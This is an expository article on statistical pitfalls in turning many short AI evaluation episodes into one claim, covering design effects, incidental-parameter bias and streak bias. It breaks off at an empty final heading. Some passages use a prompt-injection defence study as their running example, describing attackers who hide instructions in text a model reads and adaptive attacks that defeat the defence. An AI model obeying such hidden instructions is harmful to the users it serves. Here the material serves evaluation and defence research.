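# Statistical tests for combining many short evaluation episodes into one claim about a model

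## What is being claimed when many short episodes become one result?

An AI evaluation is a set of tests run on an AI system to support a claim about it, such as that a new model solves more programming tasks than the old one, or that a defence stops attackers from hijacking an assistant. Most evaluations consist of many short, separate episodes, but the published conclusion is a single claim about all of them together. Researchers usually use statistical tests to get from the episodes to the claim. Several familiar statistical tests suit data with a different structure, and on many short episodes they can produce false findings far more often than their users intend.

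An *episode* is one task, scenario, conversation or red-team session (a session in which people try to make a model misbehave). A *trial* is one scored attempt within an episode, usually a success or a failure. An *arm* is one of the conditions being compared, such as model A and model B, or the same model with and without a defence. Other writers call an episode a task, question, item or instance, and call a trial an attempt, run or sample.

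Here is a small invented data set. Two agents, A and B, each attempt the same eight tasks four times:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A, successes of 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 21 of 32 |
| Arm B, successes of 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 of 32 |
| A minus B | +2 | +1 | +1 | +3 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +2 | +9 |

Agent A succeeds in 65.6% of its trials and agent B in 37.5%. A is ahead in six episodes, B in one, and they tie in one.

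Thirty-two trials per arm may amount to only eight independent observations, because trials of the same task share whatever makes that task easy or hard. The *independent unit* is the largest group of trials that may share a cause, and an analyst should treat each such group as one observation. Here the unit is the episode, but it can be larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of MGSM, a mathematics test that repeats each question in many languages, so its 2,500 questions form only 250 independent groups.

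### Why episodes are short

Money is the main reason agent evaluations run few trials per task. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each step requires at least one call to the model, and a task can take dozens of steps. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the price of one pass (one trial per task) over several agent benchmarks. A pass over the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, depending on the model, and a pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost as much as $2,270. Running four trials per task in each of two arms takes eight passes, which would cost roughly $5,700 to $7,500 on SWE-bench Verified alone.

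Few teams seem to run each task many times. Most of the eight agent benchmarks in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) record a single trial per task, and even so the study's 242 agent runs cost about $46,000. Among the examples in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for agents that act in the physical world, two use one attempt per task and another uses three. The main experiments in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) use more, with five runs in each of 432 cells, and runs of the same cell often differed in whether the agent cleared the task's hurdle. Scores based on a single run per task are unreliable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that they vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run is used.

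Human attackers are expensive too. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) had seven experts attack a defence for a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000, or about $140 an hour. The strain on participants is also a limit. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people from regional South Korean universities to draw out a model's prejudices about people like themselves. Each participant attended a single session of two to two and a half hours, and the work caused them stress, so it would be hard to justify asking them for ten more sessions.

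Short episodes are a reasonable way to evaluate a model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, calls 20 to 50 simple tasks a great start because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Problems arise when someone tries to draw one conclusion from all the episodes.

### Which average?

In the data set above every episode has four trials per arm. Real evaluations are often less tidy. Runs crash or time out, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* includes a warning that a ranking over completed runs can depend on which runs complete. Once the counts differ, "the success rate" has more than one meaning. Suppose there are only two episodes, with ten trials in one and two in the other:

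| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Every trial counts equally | Every episode counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 8 of 10 | 0 of 2 | 8 of 12 = 67% | (80% + 0%) / 2 = 40% |
| Arm B | 6 of 10 | 1 of 2 | 7 of 12 = 58% | (60% + 50%) / 2 = 55% |

Arm A wins on the first average and arm B on the second. Both calculations are correct, but they estimate different quantities. Statisticians call the exact quantity a claim is about its *estimand*. The trial-weighted average makes sense if the number of trials reflects how often a situation comes up. If the number merely reflects budget or crashed runs, people usually mean the episode-weighted average, which gives a task no extra influence for being run more often.

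An evaluator can also choose the weights deliberately. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, imagine an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, the agent's overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%, compared with 50% if the tasks were weighted equally.

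A further choice is whether the claim covers only these episodes or the wider population of tasks they represent, and the arithmetic doesn't show which was chosen. Milletarì and Kundu point out that enough repeated attempts can estimate the average on a fixed benchmark to any desired precision, but don't reduce the uncertainty about tasks outside it. More attempts also don't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

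### What a test does

A statistical test begins with a *null hypothesis*, a statement that the analyst will give up only if the data fit it badly. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and five tosses all land the same way. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Five tosses of a fair coin have 32 equally likely sequences, and two of them are all heads or all tails, so the p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. By the usual convention, an analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is 5% or less, so these five tosses are not enough to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

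That calculation, which counts the possibilities, is an *exact test*. If its assumptions hold, its *false positive rate* (how often it rejects a true null hypothesis) is at most the advertised 5%, called the *nominal level*, at any sample size. For the coin, the main assumption is that the tosses are independent.

A *large-sample test* replaces the counting with an approximation that becomes accurate only as some count grows. Five heads in five tosses is 2.24 standard deviations above the 2.5 heads that a fair coin gives on average. A bell curve has about 2.5% of its area at least that far from its center, counting both sides, so the approximate p-value is 2.5% and the analyst rejects. But a fair coin produces five of a kind 6.25% of the time, so the test's false positive rate is 6.25%, not the 5% its user expects. This excess is called *over-rejection*. It is mild here and fades over thousands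 of tosses.

The exact test also has a drawback. With five tosses it can never reject at the 5% level, even if the coin always lands heads.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The defence works" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own null hypothesis. Zhang and Baroian's study can illustrate all three. The defence targets prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. It converts untrusted text into an image before the model sees it.

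One possible claim is that the arms differ. With fixed attack templates on one benchmark, the *attack success rate* (the share of attempts that a scorer counts as successful) against GPT-5.4 mini was 75% without the defence and 0% with it. The null hypothesis is that the defence makes no difference.

Another claim is that the arms do not differ by more than some margin. A defence is no use if it ruins the assistant, so Zhang and colleagues also checked ordinary customer-service work, where success stayed within 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points of the undefended version on three models. To test this kind of claim, the evaluator has to name a margin beforehand, say three points, and take as the null hypothesis that the true gap is at least that large. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because five tosses also failed to show one between the two-headed coin and a fair coin.

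Another possible claim is that a failure rate lies below a bound, for example that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. This claim concerns only the defended arm, and the null hypothesis is that the rate is 1% or more. Observing no successes does not by itself establish the claim, because with a true rate of 3%, 56 independent attempts would still produce no successes about 18% of the time.

In practice, one of these claims can be true while another is false. When the study tested stronger attackers, who adapted their attacks to the target, the worst-case success rate against GPT-5.4 mini on the same benchmark was 100% without the defence and 17.8% with it. The defence still made a very large difference, but the earlier rate of zero was not an upper bound.

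### How often anyone tests

Most benchmark papers report only averages. The best evidence for this is *Measuring what Matters*, a systematic review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Keyword filtering, automated screening and manual checks narrowed these to 445 benchmark papers, which 29 experts coded. Only 16.0% of those, about 71 papers, used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results.

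The same review elsewhere describes the figure as the share of papers that did "any statistical testing", and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) repeats it as the share that report any statistics. The review's first wording is the safest to rely on. An error bar is an uncertainty estimate but not a test, so at most 16% of papers, and probably fewer, include an actual test.

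The number has other weaknesses. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it covers papers that introduce a benchmark but not the many more that only use one. It also stops in 2024, before much of the recent work on agents. Still, *When the World Is the Test Suite*, from November 2026, lists variance among the things benchmarks report rarely or inconsistently, so there is little reason to think the habit has gone away.

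Most advice on statistical testing assumes plenty of data. Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, which lets a bell curve approximate the distribution of an average, but states that this requires a large number of questions. Arawjo finds virtually no guidance on which methods to use below 100 items, a range that includes suites of 20 to 50 tasks.

### Two ways for data to grow

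"Large number" needs care, because an evaluation can grow in two directions. It can take in more episodes, or it can run more trials in each. Write *M* for the number of episodes and *N* for the number of trials per episode. Let *V* be the variance of the true success rates from one episode to the next, and *W* the average variance from trial to trial within an episode. If the episodes are independent draws from a population of tasks, and trials of the same task are independent given its success rate, the variance of the overall average is

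*V*/*M* + *W*/(*MN*).

More episodes shrink both terms. More trials shrink only the second. Miller works this through for tasks whose success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives *V* = 1/12 and *W* = 1/6. Going from one trial per episode to two cuts the variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. Even unlimited trials could remove only two thirds. Spending the same money on four times as many episodes, with one trial in each, would cut it by three quarters. (Counting all the trials as if each were a new task ignores this structure altogether, and in a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu it made the standard error nearly three times too small.)

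For a fixed total number of responses, it is sometimes better to collect more per episode than to add episodes. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings and found that 5 to 10 responses per item were often too few. With the total fixed, using as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than using more items with fewer responses each. This is probably because their measure takes the absolute gap between a model's average and the human average on each item, so noise in those averages inflates the gap instead of cancelling out across items.

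The same distinction determines whether a large-sample test is reliable. Miller's standard error needs many episodes, so five episodes of 400 trials each give it a sample of only five, despite the total of 2,000 trials. Other tests estimate something separately within each episode, such as its success rate or variance, and these need many trials per episode (*N*). Five hundred episodes of four trials also total 2,000 trials, but each estimate uses only four of them.

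Four trials can give a badly wrong estimate of how much an agent's results vary on a task. In episode 1 of the data set, agent A succeeded in all four trials, so the standard formula estimates the trial-to-trial variance as zero, as if A could never fail that task. But an agent with a true success rate of 70% would succeed in all four about 24% of the time. Adding more four-trial episodes only adds more estimates that are equally unreliable.

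## Why can adding more short episodes make a large-sample test worse?

A larger sample makes a statistical test more trustworthy when the errors in the sample cancel out. But some test statistics have a small error in the same direction in every episode. Averaging over more episodes shrinks the random noise but not this error. With enough episodes, the noise becomes smaller than the error, and the test rejects a true null hypothesis because of the error alone.

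Suppose each of *M* episodes contributes one number to the test, and these numbers should average zero if the null hypothesis is true. Because of some shortcut in the calculation they average *b* instead, with a standard deviation of *s*. The sum over all episodes is then off by *Mb*, while its standard deviation is only *s*√*M*. Measured in standard deviations, the error is (*b*/*s*)√*M*, which doubles whenever the number of episodes quadruples. For an error of a tenth of a standard deviation per episode, a one-sided test with a nominal level of 5% behaves like this:

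| Episodes | Error, in standard deviations of the sum | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 100 | 1 | 26% |
| 400 | 2 | 64% |
| 1,600 | 4 | 99% |

More trials within each episode usually reduce the error itself. The same problem occurs in panel data, where economists observe many people or firms a few times each. According to *Individual and Time Effects in Nonlinear Panel Models with Large N, T* (2013), estimates that give each unit its own baseline have an error proportional to 1/*N* and a standard deviation proportional to 1/√(*MN*), where *M* is the number of units and *N* is the number of observations per unit. The ratio of error to standard deviation is therefore proportional to √(*M*/*N*), which is about 11 for 500 episodes of four trials and 0.11 for five episodes of 400.

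A shortcut can also get a statistic's center right but its spread wrong. The false positive rate then settles at a fixed wrong value as episodes accumulate. The three cases below include both kinds of mistake. All the calculations assume independent trials, so they don't cover false positives caused by dependent trials.

### Dividing by an estimated variance

An evaluator has ten paired runs of two agents, A and B, in each of 200 episodes, which give her ten score differences per episode. She wants to know whether the agents differ in any episode, in either direction. Averaging the differences across all episodes could miss this, because an advantage for A in some episodes would cancel an advantage for B in others. So she divides each episode's mean difference by its standard error, squares the result, and adds up the 200 squares.

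If she knew the true variance in each episode and the differences followed a bell curve, each square would average exactly 1 under the null hypothesis, and the sum would follow a chi-square distribution with 200 degrees of freedom. The sum would average 200 and exceed 234 only 5% of the time, so 234 is the *critical value*, above which she rejects the null hypothesis.

But she doesn't know the variances, so she has to estimate each one from ten numbers. The estimates are right on average, but she divides by them, and an underestimate inflates the square more than an equally large overestimate deflates it. If the true variance is 1 and the estimates are 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the estimates average 1, but their reciprocals, 2 and 0.67, average 1.33.

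For normally distributed scores the inflation has an exact formula. With *N* scores, (*N* − 1) times the ratio of estimated to true variance follows a chi-square distribution with *N* − 1 degrees of freedom, and the reciprocal of such a quantity averages 1/(*N* − 3). The mean and the estimated variance of a normal sample are independent, so the averages multiply, and each square averages

(*N* − 1)/(*N* − 3).

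With ten scores per episode, each episode is expected to add 9/7, or about 1.29, to the sum. Over 200 episodes the expected sum is 257, which is above the critical value of 234. The sum has a standard deviation of about 33, so the test rejects a true null hypothesis roughly three times in four.

In a single episode, the same shortcut would be a minor fault, with a false positive rate of 8.2%. From about 75 episodes onward, the expected sum under the null hypothesis exceeds the critical value. At 1,000 episodes, the expected sum is 1,286 and the critical value is 1,075, and the test rejects a true null hypothesis more than 99% of the time.

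With 100 scores per episode, each square averages 1.02, and the expected sum reaches the critical value at about 13,000 episodes. The average rises to 2 with five scores per episode and 3 with four, and it is infinite with three or fewer. With success-or-failure data, an episode's estimated variance can be zero, which makes the calculation impossible.

Adding up the standardized differences without squaring them is much safer. Positive and negative values balance, so the sum stays centered at zero and only its spread is wrong. With ten scores, each term has a variance of 9/7 instead of 1. A two-sided test that ignores this has a false positive rate of about 8.4%, which stays about the same as the number of episodes grows.

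### A separate baseline for every episode

Because some tasks are harder than others, an analyst might fit a model with a separate baseline for each episode and one common difference between the arms. Each new episode then adds another baseline to estimate. Statisticians call these baselines *incidental parameters* because the analyst has to estimate them but doesn't care about their values. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed in 1948 that such parameters can spoil the estimate of the quantity the analyst does care about.

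*Indirect Inference for Nonlinear Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (2022) uses their classic example, which estimates a variance shared by units that each have their own mean. The standard method, *maximum likelihood*, picks the values that make the observed data most probable. Here it subtracts each unit's average from its observations and takes the mean of the squared deviations. With two observations per unit, that average is usually closer to the data than the true mean is, so the squared deviations are too small. As more units are added, the estimate approaches half the true variance. If the true variance is 4, a million pairs will give an estimate very close to 2.

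New pairs don't help because they give the analyst no information about the old ones. *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) points out that the variance of each unit's estimated mean stays at half the common variance, however many units there are. *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (2017) gives the rule of thumb that the bias is of the order of the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. Each new pair adds one parameter, its baseline, and two observations, so this ratio stays at about one half.

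Outcomes in AI evaluations are more often successes or failures. In the shortest possible comparison, each episode has one trial per arm. The *odds* of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose agent B's odds in an episode are *o* and agent A's are *r* times as large. The *odds ratio* *r* is the same in every episode, while *o* varies. Under the null hypothesis, *r* is 1.

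If both agents succeed, the model can fit that episode perfectly by making *o* enormous, whatever *r* is. If both fail, it can do so by making *o* tiny. These episodes therefore say nothing about *r*. If only A succeeds, the probability of that outcome is

*ro* / ((1 + *ro*)(1 + *o*)).

Setting the derivative with respect to *o* to zero shows that the best-fitting baseline is *o* = 1/√*r*. Substituting it back gives *p*², where *p* = √*r*/(1 + √*r*). If only B succeeds, the same baseline fits best, and the probability is (1 − *p*)². With *a* episodes in which only A succeeds and *b* in which only B does, the likelihood after maximizing over all the baselines is

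*p*^(2*a*) (1 − *p*)^(2*b*).

The baselines cancel if we consider only the episodes in which exactly one agent succeeds. In those episodes, the chance that the successful agent is A is *ro*/(*ro* + *o*), which simplifies to *q* = *r*/(1 + *r*). The likelihood is then *q*^*a* (1 − *q*)^*b*. Each informative episode counts once in this likelihood but twice in the fitted model.

The usual *likelihood-ratio test* takes twice the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood of the best fit and that of the best fit under the null hypothesis. It rejects when the result exceeds 3.84, the 5% critical value of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Fitting the baselines exactly doubles the statistic, so the test rejects whenever the correct statistic exceeds 1.92. That threshold corresponds to 1.386 standard deviations on a bell curve instead of 1.96, and chance alone produces a result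 at least that extreme 16.6% of the time.

This false positive rate doesn't improve with more episodes. The exact rate is 15.4% with 40 informative episodes, 19.3% with 100, and 17.4% with 1,000. It fluctuates because *a* and *b* are whole numbers, and it approaches 16.6% as the number of episodes grows.

The estimated effect is wrong too. The fitted model sets *p* to *a*/(*a* + *b*), so it estimates the odds ratio as (*a*/*b*)². The correct estimate is *a*/*b*, so the estimated logarithm of the odds ratio tends to twice its true value. Suppose that in 100 episodes the agents both succeed or both fail 60 times, only A succeeds 25 times and only B succeeds 15 times. The correct estimate of the odds ratio is 1.67, with a likelihood-ratio p-value of 11%. Fitting a separate baseline for each episode gives an odds ratio of 2.78 and a p-value of 2.5%, which an evaluator would report as a significant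 improvement.

More trials in each episode shrink the problem quickly. With *N* trials per arm, and conditional on an episode's total number of successes, the number that falls to arm A has a variance 2*N*/(2*N* − 1) times as large as the fitted model assumes. For a test of no difference over many episodes, that gives:

| Trials per arm in each episode | Statistic too large by a factor of | False positive rate |
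|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16.6% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 9.0% |
| 4 | 1.14 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 5.6% |

With four trials per arm, many evaluators would probably accept 6.7%. Claims about the size of an effect are less reliable. If the true odds ratio is 2 and an evaluator with one trial per arm wants to show that it exceeds 3, her estimate approaches 4 as she adds episodes, and the probability that she confirms the false claim approaches 1. *probitfe and logitfe* (2016) likewise warns that confidence intervals from such models can miss the true value far too often even in large samples, because they narrow around the wrong number.

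*Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) says the problem begins when the number of baselines grows along with the data. It will eventually disappear for an evaluator who keeps running the same eight tasks, but not for one who keeps adding tasks. The calculation based on *q* avoids the problem by using only a part of the data whose probabilities don't involve the baselines. The same paper credits Neyman and Scott themselves with this remedy, and McNemar's test and the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test both rely on it. *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* argues instead that the model is ill-defined, since its list of unknowns grows with the data, and that people should distrust any method that appears to get a good answer out of it. That seems too strong for the binary case, given how the calculation based on *q* works.

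### Streaks in short sequences

A red-teamer might suspect that a model that gives in once is more likely to give in on the next attempt. One way to check is to calculate, for each session, the share of attempts following a success that also succeeded, and then average those shares over sessions. In short sessions this average is biased, even if every attempt is an independent coin flip.

Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, demonstrate this with three flips of a fair coin. Six of the eight possible sequences contain at least one flip that comes right after a head:

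| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT, TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The six sequences are equally likely, so the expected share of heads among flips that follow a head is 2.5/6 = 5/12, or about 42%, instead of 50%. The share is lower because the head before a chosen flip can't also be the chosen flip, which leaves one fewer head to choose from. In a sequence of *n* flips with *h* heads, at least one of them before the last flip, the expected share is (*h* − 1)/(*n* − 1), which is lower than the overall share *h*/*n* unless every flip is a head.

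Given enough sessions, a large-sample test that compares the average share with 50% will detect this gap. A single session's share has a standard deviation of 0.45 across the six sequences, so the bias of 1/12 is about 0.19 standard deviations. With 100 usable sessions of three attempts, a two-sided test at the 5% level wrongly rejects about 46% of the time. With 400 sessions, it does so about 96% of the time, leading the evaluator to conclude that giving in once makes the model more resistant.

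Counting every flip that follows a head equally removes the bias as sequences accumulate, but only if all the sequences have the same success rate. In the table, four of the eight such flips are heads, exactly half. Now suppose half the sessions use a weak model that gives in 90% of the time and half use a strong one that gives in 10% of the time. Most successes come from the weak model, so the pooled success rate after a success is (0.81 + 0.01)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 82%, compared with 50% overall, although no attempt affects the next. Giving each session its own baseline corrects for this but, as Miller and Sanjurjo note, makes the streak bias stronger, which is an instance of Neyman and Scott's problem.

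The bias matters in real data. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested whether basketball players have a "hot hand", meaning that they shoot better after a run of hits. They asked 26 college players to take up to 100 shots each, from a distance at which each player would make about half. Players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, and the difference was not statistically significant. For about thirty years many researchers took this as evidence that the hot hand is an illusion.

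Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that a player with a constant 50% chance of making each shot should average a difference of −8 percentage points over 100 shots. When they corrected each player's result for this bias, the average difference rose from +3 to +13 points, with a standard error of 4.7, and 19 of the 25 players with a measurable difference shot better after hits. A later replication by Avugos and colleagues had only 40 shots per player, which made the expected bias −20 points. Correcting for it changed the difference from −2 to +18 points.

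### Shuffling within each sequence

A *permutation test* corrects for the bias without requiring the analyst to calculate its size. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2021) recommends a stratified version, which keeps each player's shots separate. The analyst shuffles the order of each player's hits and misses, recalculates that player's difference, and averages over players. Repeating this thousands of times shows which averages would arise if order didn't matter. The p-value is the share of shuffled averages at least as large as the real one.

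The shuffled sequences have the same length and number of hits as the real one, so they have the same bias. For example, a sequence of three shots with two hits has three possible orders, HHT, HTH and THH, where H is a hit and T is a miss. Among the shots that follow a hit, the share that are hits is 1/2, 0 and 1 respectively. These shares average 1/2, even though the player made two thirds of the shots. The permutation test compares the observed share with these three values, so the downward bias affects both sides of the comparison and cancels. If the player's chance of a hit is constant and the shots are independent, all three orders are equally likely, whatever the player's success rate.

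The test has to shuffle each player's shots separately. Shuffling shots between a good player and a bad one would break up the runs of hits that the good player produces through skill, making the real data look streaky by comparison. Shuffling within each player avoids this, so adding players adds no hidden error. Ritzwoller and Romano also prove that any test whose false positive rate is exactly 5% for every possible success rate must be a permutation test.

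On the 1985 data, their stratified test of the difference between shooting after hits and after misses gave these p-values:

| Length of streak | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.146 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.072 |

This broadly supports Miller and Sanjurjo, whose own permutation tests also rejected constant shooting. But most of the evidence comes from one player, Shooter 109, who missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. After correcting for the number of players tested, Ritzwoller and Romano could consistently reject constant shooting only for him. Without him, the test remains significant at the 5% level only for streaks of three. Leaving him out affects the estimate less than the p-values. His corrected difference is 56 points, but the average falls only from about 13 to 11 points without it.

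Ritzwoller and Romano also calculated how much data such a test needs. In their model a fraction *ζ* of players are streaky, and a streaky player's 50% chance of a hit rises by *ε* after a hit and falls by *ε* after a miss. To detect this 80% of the time with a one-sided 5% test, the total number of shots has to be about

((1.645 + 0.842) / (2*ζε*))².

Ritzwoller and Romano consider it generous to assume that half the players are streaky by 3.8 percentage points, because that is half the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of NBA shooting accuracy. Under this assumption, the formula gives a required sample of about 4,300 shots. If the change happens only after three hits or three misses in a row, the required sample rises to about 17,000. With 2,515 shots, the 1985 experiment had only about a 24% chance of detecting the three-shot version. Ritzwoller and Romano conclude that the existing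 experiments can't show whether the typical hot hand is large or small, and these figures support that conclusion.

Adding sequences increases this test's power, which depends on the total number of trials. The formula assumes reasonably long sequences, so it wouldn't apply to three attempts per session. A rejection needs careful interpretation because the null hypothesis is that the chance of success stays constant within a sequence. The test can therefore also reject because a red-teamer improves during a session, even if one success has no influence on the next attempt.

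### When large-sample tests are too cautious

The same mechanisms can make a test reject too rarely. The streak bias pushes the difference downward, so it hides a hot hand. Ritzwoller and Romano simulated an uncorrected one-sided test for streakiness at the 5% level on a single sequence of 100 fair coin flips. The test rejected 3.9% of the time for streaks of one, 2.0% for streaks of three and 1.0% for streaks of four.

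Averaging over many sequences makes the test even more conservative. For streaks of three, the difference has a bias of −8 points and a standard deviation of about 20 points in one sequence. Averaging over 26 players reduces the standard deviation to about 4 points but leaves the bias at −8. The uncorrected test would then find streakiness by chance in only about 1 in 10,000 experiments. An equivalent test for whether hits make further hits less likely would give a false positive about 65% of the time.

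Ignoring the pairing between arms also makes a test too cautious. If both agents attempt the same tasks, differences in difficulty affect them equally and cancel when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. A test that treats the two sets of scores as unrelated still counts those differences as noise. For example, suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, and each arm gets four trials per task. When the agents are equally good, the unpaired test's variance estimate is three times the true variance, and its false positive rate falls from 5% to about 0.07%. The test would also miss many real improvements.

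When outcomes are rare, the same statistic can make a test reject too often or too rarely. Suppose an evaluator tests a defence with one defended and one undefended attack in each of 200 episodes, calculates a likelihood-ratio statistic for each episode, and adds up the results. An episode contributes zero if both attacks succeed or both fail, and 4 ln 2, or 2.77, if exactly one succeeds. The critical value is again 234, so the test rejects if at least 85 episodes have exactly one success.

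If the defence does nothing and half of all attacks succeed, about 100 episodes will have exactly one successful attack, and the test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis 98.6% of the time. If the defence does nothing and only 10% of attacks succeed, about 36 episodes will have exactly one, and the test practically never rejects. If the defence cuts the attack success rate from 30% to 10%, about 68 episodes will have exactly one, and the test detects this real improvement less than 1% of the time. Only the undefended attack succeeds in about 54 of those 68 episodes, and only the defended one in about 14. A test that compared these two counts would easily detect the improvement.

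## Why does counting every trial as independent produce false positives?

In most evaluations, the result of one trial carries information about the next, which violates the independence assumed in the calculations so far. All the trials in an episode use the same prompt, so an ambiguous or unusually hard prompt affects every one of them. They may also run in the same software environment, start from the same random seed, or face the same human attacker, who will probably retry whatever worked before. An analyst who counts such trials as independent overestimates how much evidence she has.

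### The design effect

Suppose an episode has *m* trials, each with variance *σ*², and any two of them have correlation *r*. (This *r* has nothing to do with the odds ratio above.) The variance of their sum consists of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of trials:

*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*rσ*² = *mσ*²(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

If the trials were independent, only *mσ*² would remain. Correlation therefore multiplies the variance by

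1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

which statisticians call the *design effect*. The same factor applies to an average over many episodes, as long as the episodes are independent of each other.

With five trials per episode and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The true standard deviation is then √3, or 1.73, times the one the analyst calculated. A result that she places 1.96 standard deviations from zero is really only 1.13 away, and chance alone produces a result at least that extreme 26% of the time. Other values give these false positive rates for a nominal 5% test:

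| Correlation | 2 trials per episode | 5 trials | 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 19% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 26% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 31% | 47% |

The formula doesn't include the number of episodes, so running more of them doesn't change the false positive rate. Running more trials in each episode raises it, although doing so reduced the errors from estimated variances and separate baselines. In very long episodes, even a tiny correlation matters. With 500 trials per episode and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 6 and the false positive rate is 42%. *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), explains that the number of pairs of observations whose correlation is ignored grows with the square of the group's size.

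If trials have correlation *r* with one another, *m* of them are worth *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. This can never exceed 1/*r*, however many trials the evaluator runs. The limit can be severe when a language model does the scoring. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an experiment in which models rated each item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

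### How strongly agent trials correlate

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the *intraclass correlation* for AI agents. This is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks rather than between trials of the same task, and it serves as *r* in the design effect. They usually ran 64 trials per question, using GAIA, a set of about 160 questions that call for reasoning and tools, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, depending on the model and the difficulty level.

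At five trials per task, the GAIA range implies a design effect of 2.2 to 4.1. If an evaluator compared two equally good agents on separate samples of such tasks and counted every trial as independent, she would find a significant difference 19% to 33% of the time.

A high intraclass correlation means that an agent behaves consistently on a given task, so repeated trials add little evidence about other tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues regard a high value as good news, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe the agent. But their recommended standard error (the estimated standard deviation of an average) divides by the total number of trials, as if all were independent. GPT-5 with web search scored 44.2% on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, with an intraclass correlation of 0.63. For 64 trials per question, the paper's formula gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Including the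 design effect raises it to 7.8 points.

### Pooling the eight episodes

The obvious way to test the eight-episode data set from the beginning is the *pooled two-proportion test*, which puts all the trials of each arm together. Agent A succeeded in 21 of 32 trials and agent B in 12 of 32, so the overall success rate is 33/64, or 51.6%. If every trial succeeds independently at this rate, the difference between the arms has a standard deviation of

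√(0.516 × 0.484 × (1/32 + 1/32)) = 0.125.

The observed difference of 0.281 is 2.25 standard deviations from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.024.

This calculation assumes that all 64 trials are independent and, under the null hypothesis, have the same chance of success. It also doesn't account for both agents attempting the same eight tasks. These mistakes can make the pooled test too lenient or too cautious. If the agents are equally good on every task, it is too cautious, like the unpaired test described earlier.

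If the agents attempted different tasks, differences in difficulty wouldn't cancel. Suppose A and B had produced the same totals on two separate sets of eight tasks, and trials of the same task had a correlation of 0.3. With four trials per task, the design effect would be 1.9, and the p-value would rise from 0.024 to about 0.10.

The test can also over-reject when both agents attempt the same tasks. Suppose agent A solves 70% of its attempts and B 30% on half of all possible tasks, and the figures are reversed on the other half, so neither is better on average. A random sample of tasks will usually contain more of one kind than the other, and repeated trials on those tasks will reproduce the imbalance. With five trials per arm on each of many tasks, the pooled test finds a significant difference about 21% of the time. The relevant correlation here is between the paired differences in scores,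 not the scores themselves. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) defines it as the share of the variance in paired differences that lies between tasks, which is 0.28 in this example.

Such a false positive is wrong as a claim about tasks in general, though one agent may really perform better on the sampled tasks.

### Clustered standard errors

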